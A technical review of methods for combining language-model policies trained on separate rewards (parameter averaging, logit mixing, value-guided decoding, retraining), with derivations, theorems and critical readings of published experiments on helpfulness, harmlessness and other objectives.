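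Neither result settles which method is better. The test used only 50 prompts, which across eight combinations gave 400 comparisons for GPT-4 and 240 for the human judges. Excluding ties, personalized soups won 174 and lost 154 under GPT-4, and won 67 and lost 86 under the human judges. If every comparison were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for its win rate would be about 48% to 58% and 36% to 52%, and both include 50%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same prompts appear in all eight combinations. The human averages in the table also don't quite match the detailed counts in the paper's appendix, which give 57.2% for Prompted-MORL and 54.2% for personalized soups, though the ranking is the same.

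The human results deserve more trust than the GPT-4 results because GPT-4 also supplied the preferences that trained the reward models, so a policy could gain by fitting GPT-4's particular idea of a friendly or expert answer. The two kinds of judge disagreed sharply about prompting, which did better than average when GPT-4 judged and worse than average when people did. Both sets of scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new prompts, because Jang and colleagues used the 50 test prompts to decide which saved version of each policy to keep.

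The judging criteria covered only the three preferences, so a response could satisfy them and still be wrong. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, one averaged model gave an answer that was concise and sassy, as intended, but wrongly classified the banana as neither. Another model's answer, written as if for a child, included the false claim that people once sent love letters inside bananas. The examples don't show whether averaging caused these errors, because a model of this size makes many mistakes without it.

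To check whether personalization reduced general helpfulness, the researchers asked GPT-4 which responses it preferred in general, without mentioning the three preferences. Ordinary training on general preferences did best, and personalized soups scored about the same as the starting model. Some loss relative to ordinary training is to be expected, because few people want some of the personalized traits, such as unfriendliness.

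### Adding new preferences

The main advantage of personalized soups is that adding preferences takes little extra training. Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations from eight to sixteen. For the soup, they trained two new policies and left the other six unchanged, whereas Prompted-MORL required retraining on all sixteen combinations. The soup then won 59.06% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, excluding ties, up from 53.04% with eight combinations.

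This result suggests that learning many combinations at once is harder for a single policy. But GPT-4 judged the outputs, and it had already favoured the soup in the smaller test, where people did not. If the second round of training used as many examples in total as the first, Prompted-MORL was also trained on only half as many examples of each combination.

Jang and colleagues say that the amount of training grows linearly for the soup and exponentially for Prompted-MORL, since n pairs of opposed preferences need only 2n policies but make 2ⁿ combinations. The exponential growth depends on a prompted model having to see every combination during training. A model that had learned to be concise and to be friendly might manage both together without training on that combination, in which case the amount of training would grow more slowly. For a small number of preferences, the soup doesn't necessarily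 need less training, because the original experiment trained six policies for the soup and only one for Prompted-MORL.

The larger test also kept to three dimensions, so each answer still came from an average of three policies. Adding dimensions would be harder because each policy's share of the average shrinks. With ten dimensions and equal coefficients, the averaged network would contain only a tenth of the change that training made for each preference, and the user might barely notice the effect.

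## Why does averaging parameters only approximate the optimum?

Logit mixing combines the models' logits directly, while parameter averaging combines their parameters. The logits depend nonlinearly on the parameters, so the averaged network's logits only approximate the mixed ones. The approximation is close when the models have similar parameters, but when their parameters are far apart, the averaged network can behave like neither model.

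### The error in the logits

Take the logit h of one candidate token after a fixed text, as a function of the network's parameters. Two models have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, with difference d = θ₁ − θ₂, and their average is θ̄ = wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂. A second-order Taylor expansion around θ̄ gives

h(θ₁) ≈ h(θ̄) + (1 − w) gᵀd + ½(1 − w)² dᵀHd

h(θ₂) ≈ h(θ̄) − w gᵀd + ½w² dᵀHd

Here g contains the slope of the logit with respect to each parameter, and H contains its second derivatives, which describe its curvature. Multiplying the first line by w and the second by 1 − w, then adding them, cancels the slopes:

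h(θ̄) ≈ w h(θ₁) + (1 − w) h(θ₂) − ½ w(1 − w) dᵀHd

The first two terms on the right are the mixed logit, and the last term is the error. The quantity dᵀHd measures how much the logit curves along the straight line between the two models. Halving the distance between the models cuts the error to a quarter. Lemma 4 of Rame and colleagues gives the same result less explicitly, with an error on the order of the squared distance. If the error is the same for every token, it cancels in the softmax.

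Shi and colleagues point out that averaging parameters is identical to mixing logits if training changed only a final linear layer, because the logits are then a linear function of the changed parameters and H is zero. The result still lacks the look-ahead factor, so it generally differs from the pooled policy.

*Merge and Guide* provides some evidence that the error can be small in practice. It guided generation toward helpfulness and harmlessness using value models, which score partial responses. Averaging the value models' parameters gave almost the same trade-offs as averaging their predictions.

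The error grows quickly when a coefficient is negative. The factor w(1 − w) is 0.25 for equal coefficients and −20 for coefficients of 5 and −4, which is 80 times as large in magnitude. Shi and colleagues tried these coefficients with a helpful and a harmless model. Logit mixing still produced fluent, harmful text, while the averaged network only repeated the word "Start".

### Why a shared starting point matters

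The simplest network with this problem has two parameters, u and v, and one logit, h = u · v. The table shows two pairs of models, averaged with equal coefficients.

| First model (u, v) | Second model (u, v) | Logit of each model | Averaged parameters | Logit of the averaged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 2 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 |
| (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The models in each pair behave identically, so mixing their logits gives 2. The averaged network gives 2.25 in the first row, which is slightly too high, and 0 in the second, where it has lost everything the models learned. The Taylor formula gives these errors, 0.25 and −2, exactly, because the logit is a quadratic function of the parameters.

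The models in the second row differ only in the signs of u and v, and reversing both signs leaves their product unchanged. Large networks have many symmetries like this. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the output. Two networks trained from scratch can therefore learn similar behaviour with parameters that don't average well.

Starting from the same trained model makes this unlikely. Moving from (2, 1) to (−2, −1) in small steps takes u through zero, where the logit is also zero. A model that works well near (2, 1) would have to get much worse on the way, and training normally avoids that.

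Attention layers have the same sign symmetry. They compute how much one token draws on another by multiplying a query by a key, each produced by its own matrix. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves every product unchanged. Shi and colleagues trained two T5-large models, one for relevance and one for factuality, and found that averaging and logit mixing performed about equally well. They then reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model. Its behaviour stayed the same, so logit mixing was unaffected, but averaging became noticeably worse. With equal coefficients, queries and keys that were nearly the same in both models now nearly cancel.

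The experiment shows that the result of averaging depends on how each network's parameters represent its behaviour, while the result of logit mixing depends only on the behaviour itself. Developers are unlikely to meet this particular fault, because ordinary fine-tuning would not reverse signs in this way.

Averaging can also fail when the models share a starting point. *LEMUR* (2026) trained two policies to control a simulated cheetah, starting from the same initial parameters. Their rewards were similar, weighting the same two goals 60/40 and 40/60, yet every average of the two policies performed poorly. These policies apparently started from an untrained network, so their parameters had to change a lot, whereas separately aligned language models start from a network that already writes well.

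### What Theorem 2 proves

Shi and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that sometimes no average of the specialists' parameters gives the optimal policy for a weighted reward. For the usual KL penalty, their proof is a small example with β = 1 and three possible responses, which the reference model produces equally often. Reward r_i gives 1 to response i and 0 to the other two.

The network has two layers, the first with three parameters and the second with a three-by-three matrix. In specialist i, the i-th parameter of the first layer and the i-th diagonal entry of the second are both 1, and everything else is 0. Its logits are therefore 1 for response i and 0 for the others, which is optimal for r_i. Averaging the specialists with coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ sets both of these entries to a_i for each i. The network multiplies the two layers, so its logits are a₁², a₂² and a₃².

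Suppose the rewards have coefficients of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The optimal logits are then 0, 1/3 and 2/3, plus any constant. The first logit is a square, so the constant cannot be negative. If it is zero, a₂ and a₃ must be about 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39, and a larger constant would make the sum larger. Averaging coefficients must add up to 1, so no average matches the optimum.

The loss is small in this example, although the theorem does not determine its size. The best average has coefficients of about 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and achieves 88% of the optimum's improvement over the reference model on the penalised objective. Using the reward coefficients as averaging coefficients achieves 87%.

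The failure also depends on which layers the specialists differ in. The same network could represent the same three policies with every first-layer parameter set to 1, so that the specialists differed only in the second layer. The averaged model's logits would then be a₁, a₂ and a₃, and setting each a_i to w_i would give the optimum exactly. Shi and colleagues chose the parameters by hand, so the proof does not show which arrangement training would produce.

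With most penalties other than the usual KL penalty, averaging parameters can miss the optimum even when the networks have a single linear layer. Averaging the parameters of such networks averages their logits, which gives a geometric mean of the policies, and that mean is optimal in general only under the KL penalty.

Theorem 2 therefore shows that averaging parameters is not guaranteed to reach the optimum in general. This does not contradict the experiments of Rame and colleagues, who treat Pareto optimality only as a working hypothesis.

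### When the best policy is an average

Rame and colleagues also prove some favourable results, for rewards that are quadratic functions of the parameters. Any smooth function is roughly quadratic near its maximum, so this is a reasonable approximation if the specialists stay close together. In the simplest case, each reward falls off equally fast in every direction from its own specialist:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖²

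The weighted reward is then highest at an average of the specialists, with coefficients proportional to w_i η_i. If two rewards have equal w_i but the first falls off four times as fast, the best average gives the first specialist a coefficient of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

Averaging is suboptimal when the rewards are sensitive to different parameters. Suppose helpfulness depends mainly on one parameter and harmlessness on another. The best network would take the first parameter almost entirely from the helpful model and the second almost entirely from the harmless one, but averaging uses the same coefficient for every parameter.

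Lemma 3 of Rame and colleagues bounds the resulting loss for two rewards. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any one parameter, and suppose each specialist beats the other by Δ on its own reward. For equal coefficients, their bound simplifies to

loss ≤ ¼ · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))² · Δ

The loss is zero when M is 1, at most 0.028Δ when M is 2, and at most 0.167Δ when M is 10. For comparison, the equal average scores 0.25Δ higher on the weighted reward than either specialist. Rame and colleagues note that conflicting rewards tend to differ more in curvature, which loosens the guarantee. This fits their finding that averaging works best for similar rewards.

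The bound is not very informative for a real network. M is the largest ratio among billions of parameters, and at least one of them probably has a large effect on one reward and almost none on the other. As M grows, the bound approaches 0.25Δ, the distance between the equal average and a perfect score on both rewards. An exact expression in the proof is more useful because it shows that the loss depends on how much the ideal coefficient varies across all the parameters, so a few extreme parameters need not increase the loss much.

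The quadratic model also guarantees linear mode connectivity by assumption, because a function that curves downward everywhere never falls below the straight line between two of its points. The model predicts how well averaging works when the region between the specialists is smooth, but it does not explain why fine-tuning would leave them in such a region. It also omits the KL penalty and assumes that every specialist has reached the maximum of its reward.

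### Averaging low-rank adapters

Developers often train adapters instead of whole networks, which creates another way for averaging to go wrong. An adapter's update to a matrix in the network is the product BA of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A, multiplied by a constant. Two adapters can be combined by averaging the updates they form, or by averaging the B's and the A's separately and then multiplying the results. The second method gives

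(wB₁ + (1 − w)B₂)(wA₁ + (1 − w)A₂) = wB₁A₁ + (1 − w)B₂A₂ − w(1 − w)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The first two terms on the right add up to the average of the updates, and the third is an error. In the simplest case, the network with one logit, u is B and v is A. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) each give an update of 2, so the average update is also 2, but averaging the factors gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

The error disappears if both adapters have the same A. McClendon (2026) explains in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* that training usually starts with a random A and B set to zero. Giving every specialist the same random A and keeping it fixed would therefore make the two kinds of averaging identical. If the A's are unrelated, averaging the factors with equal coefficients keeps only a quarter of each update instead of half. It also adds the products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which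 neither model learned.

Averaging the updates avoids this problem but takes more space. The average of two rank-16 updates can have rank 32, so it may not fit into an adapter of the original size. McClendon added each adapter to the full network before merging. Another option is to build a larger adapter by placing the two B's side by side, each multiplied by its coefficient, and stacking the two A's. Both options average the full networks exactly, but the error from the curvature of the logits remains.

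### Measurements after reinforcement learning

Recent studies disagree about how well averaging works after reinforcement learning. They test policies trained on different rewards or tasks, though most combine skills such as mathematics and programming rather than helpfulness and harmlessness.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, merged publicly available models that had learned mathematics from rewards for correct answers. Two models with 7 billion parameters solved 73% and 80% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Averaging their parameters produced a model that solved only 63%, fewer than the 71% solved by the base model they were both trained from. Averaging worked much better for two supervised models that scored 72% and 46%, producing a model that scored 72%.

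Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, and merged the models in pairs. Plain averaging reduced performance by 22% for the supervised models and 17% for the GRPO models. Their comparison is better controlled than that of Wu and colleagues, who used models trained with different algorithms and acknowledge that matched pairs are hard to find. It is also closer to the situation of a developer who trains every policy from one reference model with one method.

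Reinforcement learning also moved the parameters less. For mathematics, Ren and colleagues measured a total change of 0.78, compared with 6.5 for supervised training. If the curvature were equal and the parameter changes for the other tasks differed similarly, the error under the Taylor formula would be about 70 times smaller. But plain averaging reduced mathematics performance by 3.9%, compared with 16% for the supervised models, which is only about four times smaller. Some of the GRPO models' loss may therefore have another cause.

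One possible reason is that averaging two models halves the change that training made to each. Task arithmetic, which adds up the changes and scales them by a chosen multiplier, reduced the GRPO models' loss from 17% to 8.3%. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, call this shrinking of the changes signal dilution. They studied three agents trained from the same model for coding, tool use and long documents. Training had changed 3.2%, 46.2% and 54.3% of their parameters, respectively, and many of these changes were unique to one agent. Cutting the unique changes to a third of their size, as averaging three models does, sharply reduced each agent's performance on its own tasks.

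Whether dilution is an error depends on the goal. If the goal is one model with every skill, each specialist's change is needed at full strength. But if the goal is to maximize a weighted reward with coefficients that add up to 1, the optimal policy also includes only a fraction of each specialist's change in log-probability. Restoring every change to full strength would push the model toward optimizing the sum of the rewards instead of the weighted combination the user chose.

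### Repairs for interference

Several methods try to keep one model's changes from damaging another's:

| Method | How it combines the changes |
|---|---|
| TIES | Drops the smallest changes, picks the dominant sign for each parameter and averages only the changes with that sign |
| DARE | Drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate |
| RAM | Averages changes to parameters that several models changed, and keeps or slightly enlarges changes that only one model made |
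| SAR-Merging | Where two models changed a parameter in opposite directions, keeps the change from the model whose output is more sensitive to it |

With RAM, Yuan and colleagues produced a merged model that did better on average across 12 tasks than any of the three agents. Wu and colleagues' SAR-Merging raised the MATH score of their 7-billion-parameter pair from 63.0% to 70.8%, still slightly below the base model. It resembles Rame and colleagues' suggestion to give each parameter its own averaging coefficient according to its estimated curvature, though they warn that curvature is difficult to estimate for networks with billions of parameters.

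The repairs do not always make a difference. McClendon trained two adapters for Qwen3-8B on easier and harder tasks from a benchmark for digital assistants, then merged them with TIES and with a version of RAM. The two merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5% of 168 tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The adapters had changed mostly the same parameters, which left RAM few unique changes to protect. Their changes agreed in sign only 52% of the time, so the sign vote in TIES was close to arbitrary. McClendon argues that both methods therefore came close to plain averaging.

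The adapters' changes were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10. Researchers often take this as a sign that models will merge well, and some methods enforce perpendicularity. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) restricts adapters to perpendicular sets of directions, which improved average results for Llama-3.2-3B with every merging method tested. *OrthAlign* (2025) applies a similar idea to helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

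But the models that merged so badly for Wu and colleagues also had nearly perpendicular changes. The Taylor expansion suggests why the angle is a poor guide. If two training runs change the parameters by τ₁ and τ₂, adding both to the starting network shifts a logit by the sum of their separate effects plus τ₁ᵀHτ₂. This term depends on the curvature as well as the angle, so perpendicular changes can still interfere. Averaging is also affected by the curvature along each model's own change, even when the changes are perpendicular.

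The training data for alignment objectives may be another source of interference. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) merged models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Even with the paper's own method for reducing interference, the merged Llama-3 model was less helpful than a single model trained on mixed data. The paper suggests that datasets for honesty and harmlessness also reward helpfulness to some extent, so all three models change in ways that affect helpfulness, and these changes can conflict.

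## How do the two methods compare with each other and with retraining?

In most published tests, logit mixing scores slightly higher than parameter averaging, while retraining does better than both on some tasks and worse on others. Many of the differences are small. Most of the tests compare rewards without the KL penalty, so a method can look better only because it moves further from the reference model.

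### Summaries and a general assistant

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to get a reference model for each of two tasks, then trained one policy per reward with PPO. The rewards measured quality and faithfulness for summaries of Reddit posts, and helpfulness, harmlessness and humour for a general assistant. The researchers combined the policies in various proportions and scored the responses to 2,000 test prompts with the same reward models used in training.

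On summaries, logit mixing's front was mostly above those of averaging and retraining. On the assistant task, it was above averaging's front for every pair of rewards, but retraining balanced harmlessness with humour better than logit mixing did.

Shi and colleagues also combined all three assistant policies. They report that logit mixing achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging when the three objectives counted equally. The table shows the weighted reward for each mixed setting they tried. The last column gives the weighted reward of whichever separate policy does best, calculated from their scores for those policies.

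| Coefficients (helpfulness, harmlessness, humour) | Logit mixing | Parameter averaging | Best single specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| one third each | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
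| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

The 12.8% improvement is the difference between 0.44 and 0.39 in one row. The percentage means little because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward would not change any policy, but it would shrink the improvement to 3.6%. Over all ten settings, the mean reward was 0.79 for logit mixing and 0.73 for parameter averaging. Parameter averaging scored higher in three settings, all with a coefficient of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

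In every row, the best single specialist scored higher than either combination. With equal coefficients, a user who cared only about the weighted reward would do best with the humour policy alone. The theory allows this, because the pooled policy maximises the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, and a specialist may get its extra reward by moving further from the reference model. These scores therefore cannot be used to tell which method comes closest to the optimum.

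Settling that would require knowing how far each combination had moved from the reference model, which Shi and colleagues could not measure with greedy decoding. If the program sampled from the mixed logits instead, it could estimate the KL divergence by averaging log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses, since it has every token's probability under both models.

The comparison also puts averaging at a disadvantage. Shi and colleagues used the reward coefficients as the averaging coefficients, whereas Rame and colleagues' full method allows searching for better ones on validation data. Among the ten settings, for a user who values the three objectives equally, averaging with coefficients of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gives a weighted reward of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for equal coefficients. Logit mixing also improves, from 0.44 to 0.65. Both gains are about 0.2, several times the 0.05 gap between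 the methods at equal coefficients.

At the same coefficients, averaging scored higher than logit mixing on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness and humour in all ten settings. With the specialists weighted equally, averaging scored 0.22 for harmlessness and 0.46 for humour, below the specialists' mean scores of 0.31 and 0.60. Linear mode connectivity requires the averaged network to reach at least the specialists' means, so it failed for two of the three rewards. Logit mixing reached the means for harmlessness and humour but scored 0.15 for helpfulness, below the mean of 0.32.

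### Policies trained on preferences

The next experiment used policies trained with DPO and compared the combinations with a different form of retraining, MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization). MODPO trains a new policy for each set of coefficients, directly from people's choices. Suppose a developer already has a helpful policy π₁ and a dataset showing which of two responses people consider safer. Writing r_w for the weighted reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ is helpfulness and r₂ is safety, the safety reward is

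r₂ = (r_w − w₁r₁)/w₂

As in DPO, each policy represents a reward, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. MODPO takes r₁ from π₁ and r_w from the new policy, then trains the new policy so that the resulting r₂ predicts people's choices. *VC-Soup* describes the term for r₁ as a margin added to the usual DPO loss.

For example, suppose both coefficients are 0.5, and the safer of two responses scores 1 higher for safety but 2 lower for helpfulness. Its weighted reward is then 0.5 lower. Ordinary DPO on the safety data would push the policy toward the safer response, but MODPO's target is a policy that slightly favours the other one.

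Shi and colleagues trained versions of Alpaca-7B on two sets of comparisons, one for better responses and one for safer responses. They used four penalties: the usual KL penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and α-divergences with α = 0.3 and α = 0.5. Across these penalties, the front for logit mixing was generally above the front for parameter averaging. MODPO works only with the KL penalty, where it did slightly better than logit mixing. The test scored policies with reward models that had not been used to train them, which makes it harder for a policy to score well by exploiting the reward models' flaws, but it had only 200 prompts. With these same policies, negative coefficients reversed an objective under logit mixing, while parameter averaging broke down.

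A further experiment used Mistral-7B policies trained for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, with training stopped early to test how the methods perform with imperfect specialists. A reward model scored the responses on these three qualities plus correctness and coherence. The table shows the average of the five scores. The combinations used equal coefficients.

| Penalty | Logit mixing | Parameter averaging | Best single specialist |
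|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 59.52 | 57.78 | 58.95 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 59.41 | 57.59 | 58.48 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 56.02 | 54.43 | 57.19 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 56.39 | 51.71 | 56.85 |

Logit mixing beat averaging under every penalty, but beat the best specialist only under the first two. Averaging lost mainly because its responses were shorter and simpler. With α = 0.3, it matched logit mixing on helpfulness and did slightly better on correctness and coherence, but scored 37.5 for verbosity, compared with 44.2 for logit mixing. Verbosity and complexity were two of the three training objectives, so averaging did fail to combine the policies. But it would have been as good or better for a user who wanted only correct and coherent answers.

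Two other tests favour combining predictions. When Liu and colleagues averaged the parameters of their reference and aligned models instead of mixing the logits, scores on MT-Bench fell. They note that this agrees with a captioning experiment by Rame and colleagues, in which averaging the predictions of two policies worked better than averaging their parameters.

### Combining models of different sizes

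Logit mixing can also combine models of different sizes, which parameter averaging cannot. Shi and colleagues used it to combine three Tülu 2 models. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained to code through supervised fine-tuning. The other two have 13 billion parameters each and were trained with DPO, one on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the other on UltraFeedback, a dataset of response quality ratings.

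The comparison uses four tests: BBH (difficult reasoning problems), GSM (school mathematics), ToxiGen (the share of toxic responses, where lower is better) and a coding test. The coefficients in the table are for the coding, harmlessness and UltraFeedback models, in that order.

| Model or coefficients | Coding (%) | GSM (%) | BBH (%) | ToxiGen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
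| Harmlessness model, 13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback model, 13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

With coefficients of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination beat the coding model on all four tests. The improvement in mathematics was large, from 33% to 44%, though both 13-billion-parameter models scored higher on their own. In coding, the combination solved about six more of the 164 problems than the coding model, a difference that could be due to chance.

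Nearly equal coefficients gave the best reasoning score but the worst coding score, 21.95%, which was below all three original models. The weakest original model solved only seven more coding problems than this combination, so it may not really have been better. But the combination scored only slightly more than half as high as the coding model. Even a combination with a coefficient of 0.57 on the coding model scored lower than that model alone. Averaging the three models' coding scores would have predicted about 32% for nearly equal coefficients, so skills do not necessarily blend in proportion to the coefficients.

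The proof that pooling recovers the optimum does not cover this experiment, because the models differ in size and reference model, and the coding model was not trained on a reward. The coefficients are therefore best treated as settings to tune by testing the combination, rather than as measures of how much each objective should count.

### Guiding one model with value functions

*MAVIS* keeps the reference model and replaces the large specialists with small value models, one per objective. At each step, the value models score only the reference model's most likely next tokens. The method sums the scores, weighted by the user's coefficients, uses the sums to adjust those tokens' probabilities, and samples from the result. A separate constant sets how strongly the scores affect the probabilities.

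The value models start from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. In the first round of training, the reference model writes several endings for each partial response, and the value model learns to predict their average reward. In later rounds, the current value model guides the reference model as it writes the endings. These rounds help the value model recognise good responses that the reference model would seldom write on its own. However, each value model learns from endings written for its own objective. A combined policy will write endings that balance several objectives, so each value model may overestimate how well the final response will serve its own.

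The researchers tested the method with 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, on summaries and on an assistant with the same three objectives as before. The method's fronts extended beyond those of logit mixing and parameter averaging. The researchers retrained only the 7-billion-parameter model at different coefficients, and for that model the method's front matched or exceeded that of retraining.

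Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, also compared responses written with equal coefficients on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how often it preferred those from *MAVIS*.

| Opponent | Llama-2 7B (%) | Llama-2 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit mixing | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| Parameter averaging | 67.5 | 62 |
| One policy prompted with the coefficients | 35.5 | 62 |

Logit mixing was the stronger opponent in both columns, which suggests that it was better than averaging, but the judge never compared the two directly. The test also used only 100 prompts, and the judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, so the margin of error could be as much as 10 percentage points, enough to leave the wins over logit mixing in doubt. The policy in the last row was trained to follow coefficients written in its prompt. It did very well in the 7B test, but changing its coefficients gave much less control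 over the balance.

The researchers kept adding rounds of value-model training until the guided policy earned a higher average reward on the test prompts than the baselines, at a similar or lower KL divergence. Some of its advantage on single objectives therefore comes from this stopping rule. Better performance on single objectives also extends the ends of the front, so the wider front need not mean that value models are better at combining objectives.

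Unlike Shi and colleagues, the researchers measured how far the single-objective policies had moved from the reference model. For humour with the 7-billion-parameter model, the guided and PPO policies had nearly the same reward (2.38 and 2.36), but their KL divergences were 3.8 and 10.4. For helpfulness, the guided policy had a higher reward than the PPO policy (2.31 against 2.10) and a slightly larger divergence (18.6 against 17.8). The researchers give no divergences for logit mixing or parameter averaging with several objectives, so it is unclear whether one method's rewards came from moving further than the other.

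In a separate test, the researchers trained a single value model to imitate the three separate ones. A model guided by it achieved a higher weighted reward than parameter averaging in five of six settings. With nearly equal coefficients, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.79 for averaging. So the advantage over averaging does not depend on running a separate value model for each objective, though the strength of the guidance may explain part of it.

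### Comparisons in 2026

Recent papers often include logit mixing and parameter averaging as baselines for a new method, and do not always compare the two carefully. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) runs both with their published default settings, without tuning them for the task. *LLMdoctor* (2026) uses specialists trained with DPO for parameter averaging but PPO for the retrained policies, so a difference in their scores could come from the training algorithm rather than from the choice between averaging and retraining.

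*Evolutionary Soups* has the most detailed of these comparisons. The researchers trained adapters for LLaMA-2-7B with PPO on three tasks, each of which balanced different objectives: helpfulness and safety for the safety task; quality, faithfulness and similarity to the source for the summary task; and harmlessness, helpfulness and humour for the assistant task. They tried 11 sets of coefficients for the safety task and 21 for each of the others, and retrained a policy for every set. The table shows the average weighted reward, with each reward rescaled to between 0 and 1.

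| Task | Logit mixing | Parameter averaging | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.709 |
| Summaries | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.659 |
| Assistant | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.746 |

Logit mixing and parameter averaging had nearly equal average scores on all three tasks. The results for parameter averaging are means over three random seeds, while those for logit mixing come from a single run, so the differences are too small to show which method is better. The methods differed more at particular coefficient settings. With equal coefficients on the safety task, parameter averaging scored 0.517 and logit mixing 0.463, but with coefficients of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on safety, logit mixing scored 0.593 and parameter averaging 0.555.

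Retraining was clearly better on the assistant task. Its lower score on the safety task probably reflects training runs that went wrong. With all the weight on safety, retraining has the same objective as training the safety specialist, and the researchers list the same PPO settings for both, yet the retrained policy scored 0.65 and the specialist 0.96. Retraining did even worse with 0.9 of the weight on safety, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.87 for both combining methods. Without these two settings, retraining would average 0.740 on the safety task, ahead of logit mixing at 0.715 and parameter averaging at 0.713.

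Retraining was similarly erratic on summaries. With a coefficient of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on faithfulness, it scored 0.913. When the 0.2 went to similarity instead, it scored 0.458, compared with 0.736 for averaging and 0.746 for logit mixing. Combining policies has a practical advantage here, because a developer can check a few specialists and repeat any run that fails, while retraining for 21 sets of coefficients takes 21 runs, any of which could fail. Because retraining is so erratic, a single run per setting is also a poor estimate of what it can achieve.

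The researchers also measured each policy's largest shortfall from the best possible score on any objective, multiplied by that objective's coefficient. Logit mixing and averaging were again close on summaries and the assistant task, but averaging did slightly better on safety (0.190, compared with 0.202 for logit mixing). Retraining had the largest shortfall on safety (0.236) and summaries (0.268) but the smallest on the assistant task (0.165).

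The researchers' own method, which learns separate coefficients for each layer and adjusts them to the text, beat both combining methods on average weighted reward in all three tasks. It scored 0.776 on safety, 0.730 on summaries and 0.732 on the assistant task. It also had an advantage because, for each set of user coefficients, the researchers chose its best match from candidates they had already evaluated, whereas the averaged models used the user's coefficients directly.

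In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers tried many averaging coefficients for each prompt and kept those that gave the highest weighted reward. Compared with using the user's coefficients directly, this raised the weighted reward by up to 13% on the safety task and 25% on summaries. A real system could not choose this well, because it would have to know the reward of each response in advance. The possible gain is still far larger than the average difference between logit mixing and parameter averaging.

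## Do the chosen coefficients produce the trade-off that was intended?

A user who asks for equal amounts of helpfulness and harmlessness may not get them. The mixture may optimise a different weighted reward from the one the user stated, because each policy's training also affects how much its reward counts. Even if the mixture optimises the stated reward, there may be no weighted sum that can express what the user wanted.

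### Unequal penalties

The proof that pooling recovers the optimum assumes that all the policies share one β. Suppose instead that policy i has its own penalty β_i. By the formula that Liu and colleagues use for decoding-time realignment, log(π_i/π_ref) equals r_i/β_i plus a constant, so a policy contains its reward only after division by its penalty. With coefficients that add up to 1, pooling gives

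π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w₁r₁(y)/β₁ + … + w_n r_n(y)/β_n)

This is the optimum for a penalty β when the coefficient on each reward is

w_i · β/β_i

A policy with a smaller penalty therefore counts for more than its stated coefficient.

Suppose the helpful policy has β₁ = 0.05, the harmless one has β₂ = 0.1, and the user sets both coefficients to 0.5. At β = 0.1, the effective coefficients are 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.67 and 0.33, with a penalty of 0.067. Helpfulness therefore gets twice the weight of harmlessness, although the user asked for an equal balance.

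The effect on a single prompt can be extreme. In the earlier example about household cleaners, the full answer scored 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and the refusal scored 0 and 2. With equal coefficients, both have a weighted reward of 1, so the mixture should leave the reference model's odds between them unchanged. With the unequal penalties, the mixture multiplies the odds of the full answer over the refusal by e¹⁵, about 3 million.

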